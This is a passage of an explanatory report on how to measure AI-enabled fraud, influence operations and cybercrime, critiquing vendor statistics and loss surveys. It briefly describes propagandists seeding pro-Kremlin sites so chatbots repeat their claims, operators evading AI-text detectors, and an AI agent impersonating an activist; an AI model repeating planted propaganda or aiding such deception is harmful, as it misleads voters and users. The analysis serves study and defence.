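Voice-checking software may be working against cloned voices on the phone. Some banks compare a caller's voice with a recording, and UK Finance calls this an effective tool. Losses from telephone banking fraud fell 53% in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest ever. But UK Finance acknowledges that fewer people bank by phone, so there are fewer accounts to attack this way. The figures also don't show how many cloned voices the software accepted or how many genuine customers it rejected.

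The evidence on faces is weaker still. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection, write in the annual report that criminals use deepfakes to open accounts, sometimes by replacing the live camera image in an identity check with a fake video. Losses from card accounts opened in someone else's name fell 17% in 2025, to £16.1 million, which doesn't suggest that fake faces are defeating these checks on a large scale. But a criminal may open an account only to receive stolen money, in which case the loss is counted under the scam that paid into it.

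Banks could measure detection directly by calling their own staff with cloned voices, much as Mandiant's red teams test companies' defenses by staging break-ins. The banks would need to record how many fake calls their staff and software caught, and how many real customers they wrongly refused.

Having time to check a payment may matter more than being good at detecting fakes. Jagtiani and colleagues report that some impersonation frauds now take 10 to 30 minutes from first contact to payment, while older wire frauds took two or three days. They argue that banks should use AI mainly to spot doubtful payments early and delay them until a person has checked them. An employee who hangs up and calls the boss back on a known number doesn't need to be able to tell a real voice from a fake one.

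AI might also reduce the staff time that banks spend on delays. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that reviews 800 alerts a day at 15 minutes each, which takes 200 hours. If AI halved the number of alerts and cut each review to nine minutes, the bank would need only 60 hours. Those numbers are assumptions, and fraud losses could outweigh the savings if the discarded alerts included real frauds.

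## How could one tell who is winning over disinformation?

Most of the AI-assisted influence campaigns that companies exposed up to late 2026 reached few people, though some placed stories in real news outlets. This doesn't show that defenders are winning, because investigators may have missed the most effective campaigns, and view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Disinformation is the deliberate spreading of false information. An influence operation is a covert effort to sway public debate or political decisions, and it can also use genuine material, such as stolen emails.

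A bank knows a thief has succeeded when money leaves an account, but influence operations have no such event. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people at one of them to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether this was a success, because they don't know what the agency wanted.

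Defenders' successes are just as hard to count, since removing content or accounts may not prevent any harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Banning those accounts adds 29 to a count of removals but stops at most one operator, and Anthropic expects attempts to open new ones. Operators can also switch to another company's AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had shut down to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

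An AI model's refusal to help may not stop a campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### From posts to votes

The available measures run from what operators produce to what their audience does.

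| Measure, weakest first | Who can measure it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Items produced | AI companies, for their own models | Whether anyone saw the items |
| Accounts removed | Social media and AI companies | How many operators ran them, and how many came back |
| Views | Social media companies, and outsiders where the counts are public | Whether the viewers were real and paid attention |
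| Spread beyond the first audience | Outside researchers, from public posts and news articles | Whether the new audience believed the message |
| Change in belief | Researchers, with surveys or experiments | Whether people acted on the belief |
| Change in behavior | Researchers with access to voting or similar records | Usually, which of many influences caused the change |

AI's clearest effect is on the volume of content, which is the weakest measure of who is winning. The Bangladeshi operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 made-up stories, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. Ten times as many headlines would not have helped without a larger audience.

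One Russian operator used a single prompt to write seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI writing. Six tweets are a small sample, but they suggest that the main limit in this case was the size of the audience, which AI can't produce as easily as text.

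View counts can also make an operation look more important than it was. In 2017, the press reported that up to 126 million people in the United States may have seen the Internet Research Agency's Facebook posts. As Nimmo notes, that number doesn't show how often each person saw them, and it leaves out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. OpenAI (2025) describes an operation whose YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but found no sign that people had shared the videos or the media had cited them.

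### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, designed the Breakout Scale because investigators can't measure changes in opinion while an operation is under way. They can track how its message spreads, which matters because people have to see a message before it can change their minds. Investigators first look for the community where the operation planted the message, then for breakouts, when people outside the operation carry it to a new audience.

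| Category | What qualifies | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | Polish accounts that posted 15,000 tweets in minutes in 2017 and soon fell silent |
| 2 | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | A pro-China network on three platforms to which only its own accounts reacted |
| 3 | Breakouts on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
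| 4 | Mainstream media report the message | An Iranian fake story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

OpenAI and Anthropic now use the scale in their threat reports. The cases below come from their 2026 reports, including OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The rating for the last case comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

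| Operation | Category | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts against US tariffs | 1 | Little or no engagement |
| Kenyan posts praising the energy minister | 1 | None found beyond fake accounts and local influencers |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 3 | None found beyond the channels that posted it |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed expert group promoted from Russia | Low 3 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
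| Defense of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Low 4 | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but articles on regional news sites |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | Low 4 | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, but articles on several news sites |
| Russian-run research center in Latin America | 5 | False stories that, according to the operators, news outlets picked up |

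A higher category doesn't mean a larger audience. The Argentine campaign ranks above the Burke Institute because news sites carried its articles, though the institute's Telegram channels may have had more readers. The Houston rallies count as Category 6 because of the call to bring firearms, even though only about 70 people came.

The two companies also seem to apply the scale differently. Category 3 requires breakouts, but Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms. There was no sign of a wider audience, so the operation fits Nimmo's Category 2 better. Anthropic rated a campaign by the United Arab Emirates Category 3 for similar reasons. Comparing the two companies' ratings could make the operations on Claude look more successful than they were.

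None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The higher scores in 2026 might mean that attackers are gaining ground, or they might result from which cases companies choose to publish. Anthropic, for example, says that it publishes its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Investigators may also have become better at finding an operation's articles in the press.

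AI seems to have contributed little to the highest-ranked operation. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually didn't see them use it to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the center's published work was original research by Latin American employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators' claims of success also call for caution, because they had reason to exaggerate to their superior.

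AI may have helped more with an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time. Its operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real outlets published under fake bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Pitching articles takes time and good English, and AI can help with both.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly for operations that aren't meant to go viral. Anthropic found that people linked to an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2. The scale doesn't measure trust, which may make a few dozen of a person's friends easier to sway than thousands of strangers.

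### How much misinformation people see

Counting exposed operations leaves out the ones investigators missed. Researchers can avoid this by sampling what people see on a platform and checking how much of it is false. Posts have to be sampled in proportion to their views. If 10% of posts are false but get half of all views, a sample that treats every post equally would put the false share at about 10%, when it is 50% of what people see.

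In a 2025 study called SIMODS, the fact-checking organization Science Feedback and its partners measured misinformation on six platforms to supply indicators for the EU's code on disinformation. They searched each platform in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for posts on subjects that attract false claims, such as health and the war in Ukraine. Weighted by views, misinformation made up about 20% of the posts they found on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% each on YouTube and Instagram, and 2% on LinkedIn.

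These percentages don't describe a typical feed, because the denominator includes only posts on the chosen subjects. If a tenth of the posts a TikTok user saw were on those subjects, and the rest contained no misinformation, about 2% of that user's feed would be misinformation. SIMODS also counted honest mistakes, so it doesn't measure covert operations or AI's contribution. It would be most useful for judging the balance if it were repeated every year with the same method, which would show whether people were seeing more falsehoods, whoever spread them.

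### Can AI change minds?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing in experiments. The largest such experiments now test conversations rather than single messages.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had and hadn't discussed it with a persuasive AI. Training models specifically to persuade raised their effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Personalizing the arguments and using larger models mattered less. In the groups the researchers contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original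 effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier studies. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

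Both studies recruited people who agreed to have a political conversation, but a person scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post. Suppose a campaign invites 1 million voters to chat with its bot and 1% accept. If the chat moves those 10,000 people by 4 points and 40% of the shift remains after a month, the average shift remaining across all 1 million is 0.016 points. The result would be very different for a chatbot that millions of people already consult by choice.

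Persuasion can also help defenders. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Outside the laboratory, defenders face the same difficulty as propagandists, because they have to persuade believers to start the conversation.

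### AI in recent elections

The 2024 elections did not produce the flood of AI fakes many people had feared. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The figure counts fact-checked items rather than views, and fact-checkers can't always tell when AI wrote a text. Still, it suggests most of the false claims they checked didn't depend on AI.

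View counts would have missed part of the spread of one false accusation before the US midterms of November 2026. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. A voter could therefore have encountered the accusation in a chatbot's answer without seeing the video. The number of such voters and the effect on their votes are unknown.

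### How quickly defenders respond

For an influence operation, detection lag runs from the start of the campaign until a platform, an AI company or a researcher notices it. Nimmo observes that investigators rarely find operations at the beginning and often have to work out later when they started. The dates in companies' reports on individual cases give only rough upper limits on the lag, because the operators may have begun posting after they set up their websites or pages, and the company may have noticed them well before it published. The Burke Institute's website was registered in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI exposed the campaign. The Argentine campaign's Facebook pages dated from mid-October 2025, about four months before OpenAI's report.

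AI companies can sometimes shorten the lag in detecting an operation. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic argues that it may see an operation being built, while social media companies detect it once posts are circulating. AI companies lose that advantage when operators run an open-weight model on their own computers. The Chinese user whose campaign ChatGPT refused to plan described operations that relied on such models.

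Exposure doesn't always end a campaign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI's report. The institute disputes press coverage of the report.

Corrections also do less when they arrive late. X attaches notes written by users to misleading posts once enough contributors who usually disagree rate a note as helpful. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that a note cut further reposts by nearly half. But reposts over a post's whole life fell by only about 12%, which implies that about three quarters of them happened before the note appeared. If notes had appeared when half of the reposts were still to come, they would have cut the total by about 23%.

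Even a reliable detector of AI-written text would not solve the problem. OpenAI's detector, which it withdrew in July 2023, caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 500 of 10,000 posts were AI-written, a tool with those rates would flag 130 of them and 855 posts by people, so only 13% of the flagged posts would be AI-written. Newer detectors perform better, but operators also adapt. In the African and Argentine campaigns, they removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT.

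Knowing whether AI wrote a text does not establish whether the text is deceptive. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some with false authors. An AI detector would have missed that deception. Investigators found better evidence in the operators' behavior, such as requests in Russian for ChatGPT to hide signs of Russian origin.

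### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already plentiful before AI, so producing more of them changes little unless more people want to read them. Better writing also adds little, because successful misinformation usually tells people what they already want to believe. Several of the 2026 cases fit this argument. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, also found in *Cheap Tricks* that some AI-enabled operations mass-produce low-quality content that gets minimal engagement. DiResta (2026) considers it an open question in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all.

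But the public record includes only the operations that somebody caught. Suppose 20 campaigns start in a year. Companies catch 15 early, after 1,000 views each, and the other five go unnoticed and reach a million views each. The public record would show an average of 1,000 views, although the true average is about 250,000. The low figure would partly reflect good defense in the 15 cases, but it would also leave out the five failures. Random samples like those in SIMODS could reveal that people were seeing the five campaigns' false claims, though not who was behind them.

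Fakes may also gradually make people distrust everything, including true reports. An experiment that measures belief in one false claim would miss this. Suppose people judge 60% of true stories and 30% of false ones to be accurate, and a few years later the figures are 45% and 15%. Defenders would seem to have won if we looked only at the false stories, but people also reject more of the true ones and are no better at telling the two apart. Repeated surveys could track both figures, although they couldn't easily separate AI's effect from that of politics or the news business.

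False claims can also reach people through chatbots, as in the Talarico case. Propagandists may publish large numbers of articles mainly so that AI systems will absorb or cite them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, in 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) also tested chatbots on Kremlin claims and found that only about 5% of answers repeated them. They concluded that chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly because obscure subjects lacked reliable sources, not because the chatbots had been successfully manipulated.

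These percentages are attack success rates, and they depend on the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for content that spread them. Neither rate measures how often ordinary users receive false answers. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of the questions people ask, and only the companies that run the chatbots have those records.

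## Why do figures from security and AI companies mislead?

Companies hold most of the records of cyberattacks, fraud and AI misuse, and many of these companies sell protection or build AI models. Their figures can mislead even when nobody has made anything up. A company counts what its own products detect and chooses which comparisons to publish. Journalists and database compilers then repeat the result, often without the caveats.

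### From an installed product to a headline

Check Point (2026), which sells firewalls and other security products, announced that organizations faced an average of 1,968 cyberattacks a week in 2025, up 70% since 2023. The number comes from Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), which draws on telemetry, the data that the company's products automatically collect from customers' systems.

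A company usually produces a number like this in four steps. A customer installs a product, such as a firewall that filters the traffic entering its network. Some of the traffic matches a rule, for instance because it contains the code of a known attack. The product records the match as an event. The company adds up the events, divides the total by the number of customers and announces the average.

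The average number of events a security company reports per customer can rise because the company has gained different customers. Suppose 1,000 small offices use a firewall and each records 500 events a week. The maker then signs up 100 universities that record 7,000 each. The average rises from 500 to about 1,090, although no customer faces more attacks than before. This mix effect also distorts dwell time.

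Security companies also keep adding detection rules. If an automated scan used to match one rule and now matches three, a product that logs every match will record three events instead of one. A rule for a new kind of attack has no data from earlier years to compare with, and its first year of data may cover only a few months.

Attack figures depend most on what the security product counts as an attack. Indian educational institutions recorded 7,684 attacks per institution per week in 2025, according to NCN Online's *Check Point Software’s 2026 Cyber Security Report Finds India Sees 3,195 Weekly* (2026). That is one every 79 seconds, so nearly all of them must have failed. Much of this traffic probably comes from automated programs that probe every address they can find. Someone who rents more computers and probes twice as often can double the count without getting into any more networks.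 The figure may be a fair guide to attempts, but it doesn't measure successes or harm.

The choice of comparison can also mislead. Check Point's 70% rise in weekly cyber attacks covers two years, or about 30% a year. In India, the weekly average rose only 2% between 2024 and 2025. The headline *AI drives 70% surge in weekly cyber attacks in 2025* (Lagonsin, 2026) presents the two-year rise as a one-year rise and names AI as the cause. Check Point claimed only that attackers increasingly use automation and AI.

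Check Point's yearly average then reached a public database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news articles. Its entry *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* lists the average as a single "AI Incident". The reason given, in text labeled as AI-generated, is that AI systems have "directly led to these harms". The OECD's entry on a CrowdStrike report, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, was produced in the same way. The OECD warns on both pages that the information doesn't represent its official views.

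A count of the monitor's entries therefore gives equal weight to very different things. A company's summary of a year of mostly blocked traffic counts as one incident, and so could one phone call with a cloned voice. The count will also rise if more security companies mention AI in their announcements. The monitor may agree with vendors' figures, but only because some of its entries come from them.

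### Growth from almost nothing

Suppose a company that checks identities finds 5 deepfakes among 1 million checks one year and 60 among 1 million the next. It can truthfully report growth of 1,100%, because the 55 extra cases are 11 times the original 5. Deepfakes rose from 0.0005% of checks to 0.006%. A larger company that went from 5,000 cases to 5,055 would report growth of 1.1% for the same 55 extra cases.

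A tiny starting number also makes the percentage unreliable. If the company had caught 8 deepfakes in the first year instead of 5, it would have reported growth of 650%. Even with perfect detection, counts of 5 and 60 are consistent with a true increase of about fivefold to nearly fortyfold.

Shufti's *Deepfake Fraud Index Report* (2026) forecasts that deepfake fraud will rise 495% in 2026, to almost six times its 2025 level. Shufti sells identity checks, and the page with the forecast also advertises its deepfake detection. The report gives index values (2025 = 100) instead of case counts, so readers can't tell whether the growth started from 5 cases or 5,000.

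Shufti had data only for January to May, and scaled them up to a full year. This goes wrong if cases come in bursts. Suppose the company normally sees 100 fakes a month, and one gang submits an extra 1,000 in March. The first five months then have 1,500 cases, which scale up to 3,600 for the year. If the gang stops, the real total will be 2,200. The forecast growth over the previous year's 1,200 cases would be 200%, when the real growth was 83%. Such bursts are plausible, because Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes one cluster of 70 linked identities on 13 devices, and many fraudulent attempts that reused the same forged document.

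A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that fake documents account for more than 90% of the growth Shufti forecasts. They made up 11.9% of the 2025 cases, and Shufti expects about 40 times as many in 2026. The other three categories together would grow by between a third and a half.

It's also unclear how many of the fake documents involve AI. Shufti's identity fraud report describes "deepfake document fraud" as including genuine documents with a swapped photo or changed details, which forgers could produce long before AI. Elsewhere, the report limits its analysis to documents that AI generated or manipulated. Fake documents made up 80% of what Shufti calls AI-enabled fraud in the first half of 2026. If the company counted more ordinary forgeries as AI-enabled in 2026 than in 2025, some of the surge comes from relabeling.

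Shufti's index for deepfake video, the category with the longest record, stood at 2 in 2023, 83 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, so growth fell from about 4,000% to 20%. Shufti gave no 2026 projection for video, explaining that it had data only for January to May, but it projected the other three categories from the same five months. The published total implies a change in video of between a small fall and a rise of about a third.

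Annual reports can hide awkward results by leaving out measures, whatever the company's motive. Suppose a company tracks ten measures that go up or down at random. If it prints only the ones that rose, readers will see growth every year. They can spot the dropped measures by comparing each report with the previous one.

Entrust, a rival seller of identity checks, reported that deepfaked selfies rose 58% in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks*. That is much lower than the 495% growth Shufti forecast. Entrust's figure doesn't refute the forecast, because it covers a different year and a narrower category, but it is a count of what happened.

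Biometric Update's *Shufti forecasts 39X more deepfake ID documents attacks this year* mentions the caveat about the five months, but Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) omits it. Biometric Update called the 495% rise a "nearly five-fold" surge, though it is nearly sixfold.

### What counts as AI-powered?

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) reported that "AI-enabled" gangs had carried out 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%. Their summary turned this into a claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI-driven tools for assessing cyber risk. MIT took the working paper offline about six months later, after security researchers criticized it.

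The paper never defines "AI-enabled", but its tables show where the percentage comes from. They list eight gangs as AI-enabled, and those gangs' attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The paper therefore counted every attack by a listed gang as an AI attack, whether or not anyone had found evidence of AI in it. Under this method, if one LockBit member had asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of the gang's attacks would count.

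The denominator has a problem too, because it seems to leave out all but ten ransomware gangs. The total of 2,811 attacks is exactly the sum of ten gangs' 2024 figures in another table. If the other gangs were left out, the paper found only that eight of ten selected gangs carried out four fifths of the attacks by those ten.

The evidence for labeling the gangs was also weak. The paper cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that none mention AI. Siegel and colleagues also describe WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though both spread in 2017, years before criminals had generative AI. They write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022, but their source, the security company SlashNext, reported a 1,265% increase in phishing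 emails of all kinds.

The figure circulated for months before anyone successfully challenged it. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said it was based on "comprehensive, real-world data". In October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper behind it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT has withdrawn the paper, and in an editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* it explains that it removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews".

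Siegel defended the paper's main points, which he listed as the growing use of AI in ransomware attacks, the need for a way to measure it, and the steps companies can take to prepare. But if researchers still need a way to measure AI's role, the 80.83% figure did not measure it.

The authors' interests made the paper easier to distrust. It recommends AI-based risk management, which Safe Security sells, and Gooding adds that member companies pay to take part in the MIT program that published it. Gooding's employer, Socket, also sells security software. Readers can reject the 80% figure without considering any of these interests, by adding up the columns.

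The withdrawal doesn't show that ransomware gangs avoid AI. Beaumont has written that he has never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, but investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so nobody has a reliable estimate of what percentage of ransomware attacks involve it.

### Why loss surveys run high

Surveys that ask people how much cybercrime has cost them tend to produce totals that are far too large, as Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain. The researcher adds up the losses that respondents report and scales the sum up to the whole population:

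estimated total = sum of reported losses × (population / number of respondents)

If a loss estimate for 200 million people is based on a survey of 1,000, each reported dollar adds $200,000 to the estimate. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

Errors in loss surveys don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Suppose each respondent represents 200,000 people, and two respondents have each lost $500. If the first forgets and reports nothing, the estimate falls by $100 million. If the second reports $50,000, it rises by $9.9 billion. It would take 99 forgetful victims to offset one such exaggeration.

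A few extreme answers can distort a survey's estimate of total losses. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft in 2006, and its staff threw out two of the answers, including one from a person who had tried to report a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property". The two answers would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion, more than tripling it. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. Identity theft may have plunged and then recovered, or the estimates may depend on how the FTC handled a few extreme answers.

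Surveys also include few victims of rare crimes. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if a survey includes 20 victims, and losses are as unequal as wealth is in the United States, one victim will account for about half of the estimated losses. The research firm Javelin apparently based the phishing results of a 4,000-person survey on about three victims.

Surveys can even get the number of victims wrong. People who have suffered a crime may be more willing to answer questions about it, and if they are five times as likely to respond, the survey will overstate a rare crime almost fivefold. Some people also invent answers. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported cases could be false. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because the proportion of false reports stays the same.

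Florêncio and Herley suggest a quick test: divide the mean loss by the median. A high ratio means that a few answers dominate the total. For household wealth in the United States the ratio is about 4, and the Federal Reserve has to survey an extra sample of very rich households to get a reliable figure. Researchers can't easily do the same for cybercrime, since nobody has a list of the people with the largest losses. A 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner had a mean of $857 and a median of $200, a ratio of about 4.3. Florêncio and Herley would discard any survey that doesn't publish its median.

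This criticism applies less to yes-or-no questions, where one false answer among 1,000 changes the share of victims by only 0.1 percentage points. It also applies less to the FBI's totals, because the FBI adds up complaints without scaling them to the population, so a false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000. Insurers go further by checking the claims they pay.

### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm?

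An AI company can benefit from reporting that its model found thousands of software flaws, which makes the model look powerful, and that misuse reached few people, which makes the company look careful. Anthropic and OpenAI publish both kinds of figure, and outsiders can't see the conversations behind either.

Counts of software flaws can mislead because they may include unconfirmed reports. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish a candidate report, which is only a suspicion, from an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainers have confirmed, and an exploitable one, which has a credible path to an attack. Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers referred to candidates. Its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox within two weeks is firmer, because Mozilla, which has to repair them, rated 14 as high severity.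 Pesoli and both colleagues also hold posts at security companies, so their argument that repair work is becoming more valuable may suit their employers.

Other companies have reasons to play threats down. If Meta had reported much more AI-made misinformation during the 2024 elections, it might have faced calls for regulation. Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which makes software that criminals attack and might want people to think loss estimates are exaggerated. Their argument is still credible because readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

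British banks benefit from reporting that they stop a large share of unauthorized fraud, because it makes them look competent. They also benefit from reporting rising scam losses, which support their demand that other industries share the cost.

Public agencies also have an interest in the figures they report. Florêncio and Herley quote earlier researchers who warned that both security vendors and law enforcement have a "vested interest in under- or over-reporting". A police unit that needs a bigger budget benefits from large losses, while a police chief whose job depends on the crime rate benefits from small ones. You therefore can't tell which way an agency's figures lean without knowing how its funders judge it.

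### When agreement is evidence

Excluding every figure from an interested party would leave very little data. Most attacks never appear in public records, but the companies that run the firewalls, email filters and AI models see them as they happen. The National Academies point out that the early internet also spread faster than anyone learned to measure its security. Breach-reporting rules and a cyber insurance market came later and made risk easier to measure. Until something similar exists for AI, vendors' records will remain the main source.

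Company figures are more reliable for trends than for levels, if the method stays the same. To keep results comparable, a company can publish them only for customers it had in both years, using only the rules it had in both years. In the firewall example, the 1,000 original offices would then show no increase. Sophos does something close to this when it separates the networks it monitors from the organizations that call for help.

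Agreement between sources adds evidence only if one could be wrong without the others. Suppose each of three sources has a 30% chance of showing a rise when nothing has changed. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on the same telemetry, all three will be wrong 30% of the time, and the second and third add no evidence.

Check Point's figure of 1,968 attacks appears in its announcement, in news stories and in the OECD's monitor, but it comes from the same dataset each time. Overlap can be harder to spot, as when Verizon and Qualys both report on slow patching. They share some of their data, so their findings aren't fully independent.

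Sources with separate data can still share a bias. Florêncio and Herley give the example of surveys of sexual behavior, in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. The two averages have to be equal in a population with as many men as women. Researchers found the same gap in the United States, Britain, France, New Zealand and Norway, so repeating the surveys in new countries didn't expose the error. In one dataset, the gap almost disappeared among the 90% of people who reported fewer than 20 partners, so a small share of men apparently exaggerated a great deal. Comparing the men's answers with the women's, which don't have the same bias, revealed the error.

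Mandiant, Verizon and Secureworks each found, in separate data, that dwell time (how long intruders go undetected) fell. But all three leave out intruders that nobody caught, so their agreement can't show whether the best-hidden ones also stay for less time.

Reports that only partly agree can still be useful. Pesoli and colleagues compare Verizon's and Mandiant's 2025 reports on how intruders got in. Verizon attributed 20% of breaches to software flaws and 22% to stolen passwords, while Mandiant attributed 33% of the cases it could trace to flaws and 16% to passwords. The reports differ on which method is more common, so neither settles that question, but together they support the broader conclusion that flaws account for somewhere between a fifth and a third of the break-ins that investigators can trace.

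A figure also deserves more weight when it goes against its publisher's interest. VulnCheck, which sells data about exploited flaws, found no rise in quick attacks. Sophos could have used a surge in AI attacks to sell its services, but it verified almost no such attacks. Both figures still have gaps, though a wish to alarm customers is unlikely to have caused them.

### Questions to ask about a figure

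- Did the counted attacks succeed, or did a product block them?
- How many cases were there in the first and last years, and why start with that year?
- Did the customers, detection rules or definitions change in between?
- How did anyone establish that AI was involved in each case?
- If the figure is a total loss, what was the median, and how many victims answered?
- Which measures from last year's report are missing from this one?
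- Who gains if the figure is high, and who if it's low?
- Does a source with different data, and a different way of going wrong, show the same trend?

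## How can the measures be combined into one judgment?

Analysts can combine imperfect measures into one judgment by stating in advance how each would change if defenders were gaining, then checking whether measures with different weaknesses agree. The best-developed attempt, from July 2025, covers cybersecurity. It found that intruders' work had become harder and software was getting safer, but the damage had not fallen. Figures published since then support only some of the optimistic findings.

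### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Healey and Jain of Columbia University built their framework with partners in government and industry. They take figures that companies and agencies already publish and sort the trend in each under threat (what attackers do and how their organizations fare), vulnerability (the weaknesses attackers could use), or consequence (the resulting incidents and costs).

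Each group has a set of propositions about what one would expect to see if defenders were gaining. If defenders were disrupting criminals, the criminals would have to use harder methods than logging in with stolen passwords. Defenders would catch them sooner, and they would earn less and struggle to recruit. If software were becoming safer, severe flaws would be rarer, users would patch faster, and no single kind of flaw would dominate the way memory errors do at Microsoft, where they have long made up 70% of the flaws it fixes. If consequences were shrinking, there would be fewer incidents, fewer attacks that hit thousands of victims at once, lower losses and fewer deaths.

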